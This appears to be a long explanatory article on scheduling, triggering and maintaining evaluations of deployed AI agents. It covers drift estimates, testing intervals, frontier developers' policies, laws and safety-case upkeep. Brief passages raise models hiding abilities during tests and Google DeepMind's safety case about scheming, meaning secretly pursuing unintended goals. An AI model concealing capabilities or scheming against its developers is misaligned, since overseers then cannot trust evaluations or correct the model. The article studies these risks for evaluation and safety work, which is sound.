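After the adjustment, the standard deviation of a week's movement was 0.075. Zhang and Esposito then excluded the changes across the company's three updates to the live agent to see how much movement remained. The estimate rose slightly to 0.086, so the updates didn't explain the drift. Squaring 0.086 gives the 0.0074 in the illustration.

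The largest jump, of 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the most recent update. Zhang and Esposito couldn't tell what caused it. Somebody may have changed a setting that the log didn't cover, the supplier may have altered the model without changing its name, or the mix of job applicants may have shifted. The share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% between March and May. The mix of the airline's customers could also change, so even a complete record of its updates wouldn't show whether old test results still apply.

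Zhang and Esposito also calculated how long a test result stays useful if nobody tests again. They counted a result as useful until its uncertainty grew as large as the biggest change they saw around an update, 0.20 standard deviations. If P is the variance left after the last test, this takes (0.20² − P)/q weeks. With P at about 0.003, a result stays useful for about five weeks. But 14 batches give only a rough estimate of q, so the 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks.

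Zhang and Esposito didn't know the cost of a batch or the loss from being wrong, so they didn't calculate the best evaluation interval, and the five weeks is not an estimate of it. Their figures still allow a rough check on the company's two-week schedule. Reviewers' pay was $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 per fortnight. At that price, two weeks would be the best interval only if κ were about $243,000, meaning that misjudging the agent by 0.20 standard deviations cost about $9,700 a week. The company could consider whether that weekly loss is plausible even if it couldn't estimate κ directly.

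Uncertainty in q matters less for choosing a testing interval than for predicting when evidence becomes out of date. In the $5,000 illustration, the best interval falls from 7.7 weeks to 1.8 weeks as the weekly movement rises from 0.041 to 0.180, the ends of its 95% range. An airline that tested every 3.7 weeks would pay about 29% more than necessary if the true movement were at either end.

A bigger problem is that the index moved in a few jumps. When Zhang and Esposito also excluded the jump in late May, the remaining data were consistent with no drift. The formula for sudden faults may therefore fit better, but it requires the rate of jumps. With only one unexplained jump in 19 weeks, the true rate could be anywhere from one every three or four weeks to one every 14 years.

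The estimate also covers only what the checklist measures. For an unreleased version of the agent, reviewers' overall ratings fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the index barely changed. An airline that tracked only the share of correct refunds could likewise fail to notice that its agent had become rude.

### Tests that nobody can act on

A testing programme, like a single test, has value only if its results can change a decision. Zhang and Esposito prove that if a company's repairs can't depend on the results, the company pays for evaluation that is worth nothing.

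More capacity for repairs can make testing less valuable. In an example from the paper, a system has one of two equally likely faults, which would cost 10 if left unrepaired. Repairing either fault costs 1. A company that can't make repairs gains nothing from a test. If it can make one repair, it has to guess which fault to repair without a test, for an expected gain of 4. With a test, it always repairs the right fault and gains 9, so the test is worth 5. If it can make both repairs, it gains 8 without a test and 9 with one, so the test is worth only 1.

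The interviewing company had new results every two weeks but changed its live agent only three times in about five months. Zhang and Esposito took this as a sign that the company was shorter on fixes than on information, though it may have grouped its changes into a few releases. They also checked whether code changes tended to come soon after reviewers finished a batch. Of 27 groups of changes, 63% came within a week of a finished batch, compared with 67% expected by chance. This is weak evidence that the results had no influence, because the same check detected the link only 37% of the time in a simulation where every change followed a finding.

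Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems, which supports the finding that the agent improved. But the company evaluated the agent throughout, so we can't measure how much evaluation helped by comparing against a period or group without it. In September, the company received 428 fewer complaints than it would have if the ratio of interview complaints to technical complaints had stayed at its May level. If each complaint cost $100 to handle, evaluation would need to have caused at least 18% of that reduction to cover the reviewers' pay. The average reduction from June to September was much smaller, so the required share could be higher.

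An airline that can revise its agent only every 12 weeks, and has no other way to respond to a failed test, would gain little from testing every 3.7 weeks. It would do better to test once, shortly before each revision. But if it can send all refunds to clerks as soon as a test fails, it can act on every result, so testing every 3.7 weeks makes sense.

### When to renew a mammography model

A similar calculation can show how often to retrain a model. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) studies insurance for AI that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. It assumes that the model gets steadily worse, and that each contract renewal includes retraining that restores the model's original quality. Frequent renewals are expensive, but if renewals are too far apart, the model's owner is left with more risk than the contract allowed for.

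They measure risk by the average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios, which is $22.0 million a year for a screening service and $10.0 million for a clinic that examines women with symptoms or abnormal scans. The owner has to hold capital against large losses, so each extra dollar of this risk costs it about 26 cents a year. If the yearly cost of the risk grows steadily by s a year and a renewal costs C, it is best to renew after √(2C/s) years. The growth isn't exactly steady, so they solved a more general equation to get the times below.

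| Setting | Drift rate a year | Renewal costs 2% of the original risk | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 0.10 | 15.8 months | 25.4 months | 36.8 months |
| Screening | 0.60 | 6.8 months | 11.5 months | 18.3 months |
| Diagnosis | 0.10 | 18.3 months | 32.0 months | 51.6 months |
| Diagnosis | 0.60 | 9.9 months | 25.4 months | Never |

At the slower drift rate, the model loses about 10% of its ability to distinguish cancers from healthy tissue each year, and at the faster rate about 45%. The screening results stay close to the square-root rule. Raising the renewal cost fivefold, from 2% to 10%, makes the slow-drift interval 2.3 times as long, while the rule gives √5, or about 2.2.

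The rule fails for fast drift in diagnosis, because the extra risk levels off. Retraining then reduces risk only until the model gets worse again, and if the total saving is less than the cost of renewal, the owner should never renew. This result is partly an artefact of the formula Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki used for the diagnostic model, in which accuracy can't fall below a certain level however long the model drifts, though a real model might keep getting worse.

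The owner could instead adjust the score above which the model flags a scan. With slow drift and a renewal cost of 5%, this extends the best interval from 32.0 to 46.5 months in diagnosis, but hardly changes it in screening. Restoring the original level of risk still requires retraining.

These intervals between renewals are much longer than the airline's 3.7 weeks between tests, but the two aren't directly comparable, because every renewal includes a repair, while a test only shows whether the agent needs one. The drift rates are also assumptions, so a hospital would still have to test its model to find out how quickly it was getting worse.

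### When detection comes too late

The interval formulas assume that finding a fault sooner reduces the harm, which may not be true of an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose the agent has the tool mentioned earlier, which could cancel a whole day's bookings at a cost of $50 million, and each year there is a 1-in-500 chance of a fault that would trigger it. Entering the $50 million as a weekly loss in the formula for sudden faults would give an interval of 2.3 weeks. But if the agent cancels the bookings within an hour of the fault appearing, a test two weeks later would be too late to prevent the loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year at any practical interval, so regular testing would only add to the cost.

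Testing can help if there is some warning. Suppose the agent always makes small, detectable mistakes for four weeks before the disaster. If the airline could act at once, a perfect test every four weeks would catch every fault in time. Testing less often would miss some faults, and testing more often would catch no more. The best interval is therefore the length of the warning minus the repair time, and the square-root rule no longer applies. If repairs took one week, the airline would have to test every three weeks. If they took more than four weeks, no schedule would help.

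Even then, testing may not be the best response. At $5,000 a round, testing every four weeks costs $65,000 a year. That is less than the expected loss of $100,000, but more than the $20,000 a year it would cost to remove the tool. If the chance of the fault were below about 1 in 770 a year, testing would cost more than the expected loss. Removing the tool would still be worthwhile if the chance were above the 1 in 2,500 calculated earlier.

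The warning time is also unlikely to be so regular. If it averaged four weeks but the disaster was equally likely to happen at any moment after the fault appeared, testing every four weeks would miss 37% of the faults. Weekly testing would cost $260,000 a year and still miss 12%. The airline would also have little basis for estimating the warning time of a disaster that had never happened.

Research on factory inspection considers the option of not starting a process at all. *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012) finds that more frequent sampling is always better when sampling is free. When sampling costs money, only a limited range of intervals is worthwhile, from about 3 to 16 units of time in one example. Sampling much more often would cost too much, and if samples would come much less often, the factory should not start the process, because a fault could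 do too much damage before the next sample. By the same reasoning, the airline should leave the cancellation tool switched off unless other software can block a mass cancellation before it takes effect.

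## Tests triggered by events, and the schedules developers have published

A regular schedule is useful for changes that the airline can't foresee. But the airline makes many changes itself, so it knows about them in advance, and it hears about others from customers. It can therefore supplement the schedule with *triggers*, which are events or measured thresholds that prompt a new evaluation whatever the date.

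Testing only on a schedule misses any fault that appears and does its damage between two rounds, and most rounds find nothing. In the earlier illustration, the airline tests every 3.7 weeks for a fault that arises about once a year. It pays $70,000 a year for 14 rounds, and about 13 of them find no new fault. An ideal trigger would start a round only when the agent had changed, but real triggers miss some changes and raise some false alarms.

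### After a change to the system

Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend evaluating a company's AI system after every change to its code, prompt or model version. A new tool or a new group of users should also count as a change, and each needs new test scenarios. If the airline lets the agent issue hotel vouchers, none of the existing scenarios will involve a voucher, so the agent could pass them all and still give one to anybody who asks. If the airline opens the service to travel agencies, the agent stays the same, but requests about other people's bookings become routine.

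Many of these evaluations will be unnecessary because the change was trivial, such as a corrected spelling mistake. Others will raise a false alarm because the agent sometimes fails by chance. Suppose the airline makes 100 changes a year and runs its 50 core scenarios once after each. At $3.60 a trial, that costs $180 per change, or $18,000 a year, which is more than its whole $10,800 budget for trials. If the agent normally fails 2% of these trials, it will fail at least one in 64% of runs of the 50 scenarios, even when the change did no harm. The airline therefore needs a higher threshold before it pays for a full round. The table compares three thresholds, assuming that a harmful change raises the failure rate to 10%.

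| Failures needed to start a full round | Chance of a false alarm in each run | Chance of catching the harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 8% | 89% |
| 4 | 2% | 75% |

Testing the changes in monthly batches would cut the cost to $2,160 a year. With a threshold of three failures, the airline would get about one false alarm a year instead of eight. But if a run failed, the airline wouldn't know which of the eight or so changes in the batch caused it. It could remove half of them, test again, and keep halving the possible causes, which would take about three more runs if the results were clear. It might still test a new model by itself, because a new model can affect every kind of conversation.

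Badagi and colleagues sort tests into five layers. The lowest covers ordinary software and infrastructure, and the next three cover single components, the behaviour of an agent, and workflows with several agents. The top layer measures business outcomes. Some layers take more effort to test than others, so the airline could run each on its own schedule. It could check the payment cap after every code change, because that test is quick and gives the same result every time. It could run the core scenarios with each monthly batch, and compare the refunds it paid with those it owed once a quarter.

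A test triggered by a change won't run if nobody reports the change, as with a supplier's silent update or whatever caused the unexplained jump in the job-interview agent. Badagi and colleagues therefore recommend testing the prompts continuously as well as at release.

### After a drift in the data

The airline could look for unannounced changes by checking its records every week for shifts in what customers ask or what the agent does, such as a change in the share of conversations that end in a refund. Monitoring that share would miss a fault that left it unchanged, for example if the agent refunded the wrong tickets but the same number of them. It could also miss a slow change. If the airline compares each month with the one before and raises an alarm only at a change of five percentage points, the share could rise by one point a month for years without triggering an alarm.

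False alarms add up when the airline monitors many figures. Suppose it monitors 20 independent figures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week. It would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm each week, which would lead to nine or ten unnecessary investigations a year. These would cost about $1,700 in total if each involved one run of the core scenarios, but about $47,000 if each involved a full round.

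Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested a drift trigger on a model that predicts which borrowers will default. Their data covered about 1.35 million loans. They trained the model on loans issued before 2010, then measured its performance on loans from each of the next nine years.

Their drift score measures how much each year's loans differ from recent ones, typically those of the previous three years. It combines shifts in numbers, such as borrowers' incomes, with shifts in categories, such as the purpose of the loan. The response depends on the score:

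- If drift is low, the lender does nothing.
- If drift is moderate, the lender *recalibrates* the model when its predicted probabilities have become too inaccurate. This adjusts the probabilities without changing how the model ranks borrowers.
- If drift is severe, the lender retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if its measured performance is poor.

Rahman and Tabassum charged 5 units for retraining and 1 for recalibration. They measured how well the model tells borrowers apart using *AUC*, the chance that it rates a random borrower who defaults as riskier than a random borrower who repays. Random guessing would score 0.5. *Volatility* is the sum of the average year-to-year changes in AUC and in the error of the predicted probabilities.

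| Policy | Cost | Average AUC | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.608 | 0.032 |
| Recalibrate every year | 9 | 0.608 | 0.042 |
| Retrain every year | 45 | 0.661 | 0.031 |
| Respond to drift | 12 | 0.641 | 0.029 |

The drift policy achieved about 62% of the AUC improvement from yearly retraining, at 27% of the cost. It also had the lowest volatility, though the uncertainty ranges for all four policies overlap.

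The comparison probably favours the drift policy too much. Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using the same nine years on which they judged it, which a lender in 2010 couldn't have done. They also didn't compare it with a slower fixed schedule. The policy retrained the model only once after the start, so retraining on a fixed date halfway through might have done as well. The cost figures may not be comparable either. One retraining and two recalibrations come to 7 units, and the total reaches 12 only if the first training is included, but the figure for the model that was never updated leaves out its first training.

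For an evaluator, the main limitation is that the policy triggers repairs, not tests. The lender measures the model's performance every year under all four policies, and none of the costs includes that measurement. A lender eventually learns who repaid, but the airline has to pay for trials and for people to read the transcripts. If the airline tested only after an alarm, it would lack the yearly measurements that the lender's rule relies on.

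The airline can still match its response to the size of the drift, as the lender does. After a moderate shift in requests, it could run the core scenarios, and it could save the full round for a severe shift or a poor core result. The experiment also gives the airline a reason not to react to every small change. Recalibrating every year made the predicted probabilities more accurate on average but raised volatility, which Rahman and Tabassum attribute to the adjustments following short-term noise. Under the first branch of the rule, the lender does nothing at low drift even if measured performance has collapsed. The airline shouldn't copy that branch, because a failed test is a reason to act whether or not customers' requests have changed.

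### After an incident

A complaint, a financial loss or a near miss can also start a new round of testing, much as unwanted behaviour led OpenAI to pause access to its long-running model. Such a trigger responds to real failures, but only after somebody has noticed and reported one. Suppose customers report one in ten cases in which the agent reveals their travel plans, and the airline investigates after three reports. On average, the agent will have revealed 30 customers' travel plans by then. An incident trigger also can't prevent a catastrophe if that is the first failure.

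False alarms take up staff time. If the airline receives 200 complaints a month and a clerk needs 15 minutes to check each transcript, the checks take 50 hours a month. The airline could set the threshold by severity, so that one credible report of a privacy breach starts an investigation, but complaints about baggage fees start one only when there are more than usual.

Good triggers would let the airline test less often on fixed dates. Suppose the triggers catch three quarters of new faults immediately. The regular rounds then only have to find the remaining quarter, and under the square-root rule the best interval between rounds doubles from 3.7 weeks to 7.4. The combined cost of regular testing and undetected faults falls from $2,720 a week to $1,360, before adding the cost of the triggers. To check that three-quarters figure, the airline has to keep some regular rounds and count the faults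 that only those rounds reveal.

### What frontier developers promise

Companies that build the most advanced models have published their own schedules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the current version, 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released and any internal models that it judges to pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

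Anthropic doesn't publish a new Risk Report with every release, but two events call for a separate analysis of a single model. The first is the release of a model it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is a finding that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic then has 30 days from the finding to publish, regardless of when its staff began using the model.

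A Risk Report may describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, the published account could be seven months old by then. The test results in it could be older still, because the policy requires evaluations of every model a report covers but sets no limit on their age.

An evaluator reruns tests to find out whether a system's behaviour or abilities have changed, and reassesses a report to find out whether the same test results now imply a different risk. If fraudsters start buying stolen booking numbers in bulk, the airline's old results may still describe its agent accurately, but the expected loss from refunds to strangers has grown. Rereading the old results won't reveal that a supplier has changed the underlying model, however. Better tools can also make new tests necessary even when the model is the same, because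 users may now be able to get more out of it.

Google DeepMind's rules call for a new risk assessment mainly when a model's capabilities change (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The company assesses a new frontier model's risks for its first external release. It assesses a later version if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It checks for these changes with automated benchmarks and other tests, for example after a training run. It can skip steps when an earlier assessment is still appropriate. Google DeepMind also promises to update the rules at least once a year, but the update doesn't require it to retest any model.

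OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This protects against releasing an untested model, but no later stage triggers a review once the model is in public use. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework treats any single test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. In it, OpenAI promises to reassess its evaluations "as needed", without giving a date.

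### Triggers based on training compute

Developers have also used *training compute*, the number of calculations that go into training a model, to decide when to test. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much compute it will use, so it can schedule the tests in advance. A model also can't hide its training compute the way it might hide an ability during a test.

Anthropic used this kind of trigger from its early policies until 2026. Under the October 2024 version, a model needed a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. It also needed one after six months of fine-tuning and other improvements made after its initial training. Anthropic measured these improvements in months because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

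The interval had previously been three months. Anthropic (2026) says that it extended the interval to avoid rushed work, because the shorter one had made teams put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough ones. It also acknowledges that it completed one set of evaluations three days late, and says that the delay let its teams draw out the models' abilities more fully. Rushing makes weak elicitation more likely. The formulas for the best interval don't account for the effects of rushing, because they assume that a test is equally good however often the evaluator runs it.

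The difference between raw and effective compute can be large. In the current policy's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a trigger set at a fourfold increase in effective compute would be reached after about seven and a half months. A trigger set at a fourfold increase in raw compute would take 15 months, and effective compute would have grown 16-fold by then.

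In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A rule that required tests only above that number would not have covered them. Kaplan adds that public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high, so a regulator that relied on them could also have tested the wrong models.

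This is a strong objection to using raw compute alone. Training compute also doesn't measure how much a model reasons when someone uses it, and GPT-5's score on CyberGym nearly tripled with more reasoning and no further training. Effective compute avoids part of the problem, but a company has to estimate how much its algorithms have improved. It may need to test the model's performance to do so, and the trigger is then close to one based on capability. Raw compute could still serve as an early warning, as long as developers never skip testing a model because its figure is low.

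Anthropic no longer uses a compute trigger to time its tests, and it has also changed what it commits to do in response to the results. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The current policy commits it to delay only in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, though it can still choose to pause at other times. A test is more useful when its result is certain to affect a decision, so this change may matter more than the length of the interval between tests.

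### How the schedules were graded

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, including evaluation frequency. For full marks on frequency, a company had to commit to regular retesting based on both elapsed time and growth in effective compute, and to explain its choice. The table shows five of the scores.

| Company | Rule for testing again | Score |
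|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four times the effective compute, or six months of later improvements | 100% |
| Naver | Every three months, or a sixfold increase in performance | 90% |
| Microsoft | At least every six months | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | New capabilities or a material increase in performance | 10% |
| OpenAI | No stated frequency | 0% |

Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Amazon scored zero because its promise to revisit its framework every year doesn't commit it to retesting its models.

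These scores rate documents, and a company may test more or less often than it promises. Some of the documents are out of date. Anthropic earned full marks for a policy that it replaced in February 2026, and the new one would probably score lower because it sets dates for reports instead of tests. OpenAI's zero is for the Preparedness Framework, and the company published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Kaplan's argument also weakens the case for including compute in the criterion, although the criterion refers to effective compute.

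Stelling and colleagues object to Google DeepMind's approach because the company may notice a jump in capability only when it is too late to prepare safeguards. They recommend frequent testing that doesn't depend on noticing a jump first. Google DeepMind partly addresses this objection by setting *alert thresholds* below the dangerous level, which are meant to signal that a model might reach that level before the next risk assessment. The company may also test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up.

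This works only if the margin is large enough. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 and scores rise by 5 points a month. The company tests every three months and needs four months to build safeguards. The model could gain 15 points before the next test and another 20 while the company prepares, so the alert threshold should be 65. If progress were twice as fast, the threshold should be 30.

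Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled its testing interval from three months to six, so each interval covered about 3.8 times as much progress as before the acceleration. For slow drift, the square-root rule would shorten the interval by a smaller factor than the increase in speed. But a company that has to act before a model uses up a fixed safety margin must shorten the interval at least in proportion to that increase.

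Frequent testing is most useful for gradual gains, such as those from better tools built around an existing model. Google DeepMind's trigger could miss these because it depends on differences between versions. Testing on fixed dates helps less with a sudden jump. If one training run raised a model's score from 60 points to 90, the company would have two months, at the old pace of improvement, to build safeguards that take four. A test scheduled for after the run would give no earlier warning than one triggered by the end of the run. The company would have to test partly trained versions or prepare the safeguards before training began.

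### Deadlines in law

The EU's Code of Practice combines a schedule with triggers. Providers that sign it must update the risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if they have reason to think their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. They can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. Providers can't be sure nothing has changed without running tests, so the exemption is safest for those that already retest regularly. As in Anthropic's policy, the deadline applies to the report, and providers choose when to run the lighter-touch tests.

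California's SB 53 gives some force to companies' own testing schedules. According to Stelling and colleagues, the law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This could discourage precise promises, because a company that commits to testing every three months might break its own rule by being three days late, whereas it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to test "as needed".

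Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. An annual audit is too infrequent to catch most changes in a model, but it could show whether a company kept to its own schedule and ran tests when its triggers were met. If auditors only compare a company's conduct with its framework, a company that promised no retesting could pass with test results that are years old.

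## Keeping a safety case up to date

A company can run every test on schedule and still rely on results that no longer justify using its system. A safety case helps prevent this by recording which conclusions depend on which results. When something changes, the company can trace what the change affects and renew only that part of the case.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A *claim* is a statement about the system that is either true or false. *Evidence* is a record that establishes facts, such as test results. An *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes two more elements, the objectives the system must meet and the scope within which the safety case holds.

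Suppose the airline's main claim is that wrong refunds by version 4 of its agent will cost no more than $10,000 a month on average. The table shows an invented safety case for this claim.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could make the evidence out of date |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 1,000 conversations ends in a wrong refund | 3,000 trials without a failure, drawn from real conversations | A new model, new instructions or new kinds of request |
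| The agent can't refund more than $200 in one conversation | A test of the cap in the payment software | A change to the payment software |
| The agent handles at most 50,000 conversations a month | Traffic records | Growth in traffic |

The argument multiplies 50,000 conversations a month by a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 and a cap of $200, which gives a loss of at most $10,000 a month. If traffic doubled, the other two supporting claims would still hold, but the loss could reach $20,000 a month. The airline could restore the main claim by halving the cap. Another 3,000 trials without a failure would also restore it, by halving the upper bound on the failure rate. If nobody had written the argument down, the manager who watched traffic grow might not know that a safety claim depended on traffic.

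The argument also has to show why the evidence is relevant. The 3,000 trials support the first claim only if they resemble the conversations customers have now. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published AI safety case that gives no argument connecting its evidence to its claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Without that argument, the case is harder to maintain because nobody has listed the assumptions to check later.

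### Choosing what to renew first

The airline should start with evidence that is likely to be out of date and that the main claim depends on heavily. A rough score for each result is the chance that it no longer holds, multiplied by the chance that the main claim would then be false. The figures below are illustrative.

| Evidence | Chance it is out of date | Chance the main claim would then be false | Score | Cost of renewing it |
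|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund trials | 20% | 50% | 10% | $10,800 |
| Test of the payment cap | 2% | 90% | 1.8% | $50 |

The main claim depends more on the cap, but the refund trials are ten times as likely to be out of date, so they have the higher score. However, testing the cap deals with about 39 times as much of the risk per dollar, so the airline should do that straight away and then pay for the trials. If engineers replaced the payment software, the chance that the cap test was out of date might rise to 30%. Its score would then be 27%, higher than that of the trials even before considering cost.

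### Safety performance indicators

The airline also needs to know when a claim stops being true between tests. A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in a safety case. The idea comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) explains that crossing the threshold indicates that the claim is false. The agent's average reply time is an ordinary performance measure. The share of conversations that end in a wrong refund becomes a safety performance indicator once the airline ties it to the first claim in the table, with a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

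That share is a *lagging* indicator, because it measures harm that has already happened. For a driverless car, lagging indicators include accidents and the number of times a human driver had to intervene. A *leading* indicator gives an earlier warning. For a car, it might be the number of objects that the vision system classifies with low confidence, and for the airline, the number of refunds above the cap that the agent tries to make.

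Lagging indicators can be slow to reveal rare failures. Suppose clerks check 1,000 random conversations a month. If the agent made wrong refunds at twice the permitted rate, the clerks would still find none in about 14% of months. The agent's attempts to exceed the cap are a leading indicator. If it normally made 40 a month, the airline would probably notice a doubling within a week or two. But attempts might double because more fraudsters were targeting the agent, even if the cap stopped every one. A rise in the leading indicator is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the lagging indicator is better evidence of how much harm customers or the airline have suffered.

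### Turning counts into confidence

Herd and colleagues propose a way to update confidence in a claim automatically as measurements arrive. They use *subjective logic*, which divides confidence into three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. If r observations support the claim and s count against it, then

belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

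uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

The 2 is a common setting that controls how quickly uncertainty falls. With this setting, the method starts from the same Beta(1, 1) distribution as Thompson sampling.

Herd and colleagues give the example of a driver-assistance system that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In testing, it detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, so belief was 0.956, disbelief 0.043 and uncertainty 0.001. If it had detected 9 cones out of 10, they would have been 0.750, 0.083 and 0.167. The uncertainty of 0.001 reflects only the size of the sample, so Herd and colleagues increased it by hand to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data.

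A belief of 0.956 is the detector's success rate, slightly adjusted, not a 96% chance that the detector is good enough. The formula gives 0.956 whether the detector has to find 90% of cones or 99%, even though this test would show almost conclusively that it met the first requirement and failed the second.

After release, a monitor checks the video in groups of ten frames. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The method first adds the ten results to the existing evidence, which lowers uncertainty. If there were any violations, it then moves some of the belief to disbelief without changing the uncertainty.

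Without this penalty, a large body of old evidence would hide a new problem. Suppose the detector fails in two of the next ten frames, and each frame counts as much as one cone in the original test. Adding the counts lowers belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. Now suppose, for illustration, that the penalty moves a share of the belief equal to the disbelief in the latest ten frames, which is 2/12. Belief then falls to 0.796, and it would take about 7,550 frames without a violation to bring it back to 0.95. Recovery would be faster if the developers had added uncertainty at the start, because the old evidence would then carry less weight.

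Herd and colleagues tried the method in a driving simulator. When the detector missed several cones, probably because they were partly hidden, belief in the claim fell and then recovered slowly. By the end of that run, both belief and uncertainty were lower than at the start. In a run without violations, belief rose gradually. A short night-time run provided too little evidence to remove all the uncertainty. These results show that the rule reacts as its designers intended, but not that any level of belief corresponds to a particular accident rate.

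Using the method on a real road would be harder. The simulator records where every cone is, so the monitor can count the cones the detector misses. A real car has no such record, and an airline often doesn't know that a refund was wrong until a clerk checks it. The method also assumes that each group of frames is independent of the others, although neighbouring frames usually show much the same scene.

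Another weakness of the monitor's rule is that it counts a frame with no cones as a success, so a long drive on an empty road would raise confidence in the cone detector. The airline would make the same mistake if it counted conversations about baggage fees as evidence that the agent handles refunds safely. It should count only conversations in which a wrong refund was possible.

### An update rule that isn't Bayesian

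The penalty is a deliberate departure from *Bayesian updating*, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. Herd and colleagues argue that a violation calls for a prompt response, while a period without violations is only weak evidence of safety. But after a penalty, the belief figure is no longer a probability based on the evidence alone, so the airline couldn't multiply it by a loss to find an expected cost. It could still use the figure as an alarm, for example by sending all refunds to clerks when disbelief passed a set level.

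A Bayesian calculation can also react quickly if it allows for the possibility that the system has changed. Suppose a working detector fails in 1% of frames, a broken one fails in 50%, and there was a 1% chance that the detector broke just before the latest ten frames. If it failed in two of those frames, the chance that it is broken would be about 10%. If it failed in three, the chance would be 91%. The developers could then decide separately how much risk to accept, and switch the detector off at 10% if a missed fault would be much worse than a false alarm. This approach seems better when developers can estimate how a broken system would behave, but the penalty is simpler when they can't.

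Confidence should also fall when no new evidence arrives. Herd and colleagues suggest increasing uncertainty over time, but leave the details to future work. For example, the airline could halve the weight of each trial every month. After six months, its 3,000 clean trials would count as about 47, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 6%. How fast the weight should fall depends on how quickly the agent drifts, which few companies have measured.

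### Renewing the case after an update

Changing the numbers isn't enough when the airline replaces part of the system, because the old evidence may describe something that no longer exists. Lee and colleagues propose a *continuous-evolution pattern*, a reusable outline for renewing a safety case after each change. The main claim becomes that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The developers support it in four ways:

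- They show that the update followed a formal procedure, with a way to return to the old version.
- They compare the new version with the old one and find no statistically significant decline in safety.
- They show that the safety performance indicators remain within limits declared beforehand.
- They keep a record of the retesting and of who approved the revised safety case.

Each piece of evidence is labelled with a date and the agent version it describes, so a reader can see which results came from an earlier version.

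A small test makes the comparison in this outline too easy to pass. Suppose the old agent fails 2% of trials and the new one fails 4%. With 200 trials of each, the airline would usually find no statistically significant difference, although the failure rate had doubled. A better standard is *non-inferiority*, which requires evidence that the new version is worse by no more than a stated margin. Lee and colleagues use it in a different pattern, which compares an AI system with the people or software it replaces. However, if both versions failed 2% of trials, the airline would need about 2,400 trials of each to have an 80% chance of showing that the failure rate hadn't risen by more than one percentage point.

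The airline should compare each new version with the one it first approved, as well as with the previous one. Comparing only with the previous version can miss a slow decline, just as month-by-month monitoring can.

An airline's safety case would probably combine several patterns. Lee and colleagues give the example of a conversational agent whose developers use one pattern to record newly discovered risks, another to compare the agent with a human helpdesk, and the continuous-evolution pattern to manage updates. The developers can then revise one part without rewriting the rest. The paper's case study uses the comparison pattern to compare human reviewers with an AI system that helps score bids for government contracts, so it provides little evidence about how well the continuous-evolution pattern works in practice.

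### An outside review of a published case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. According to this argument, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances. Google DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

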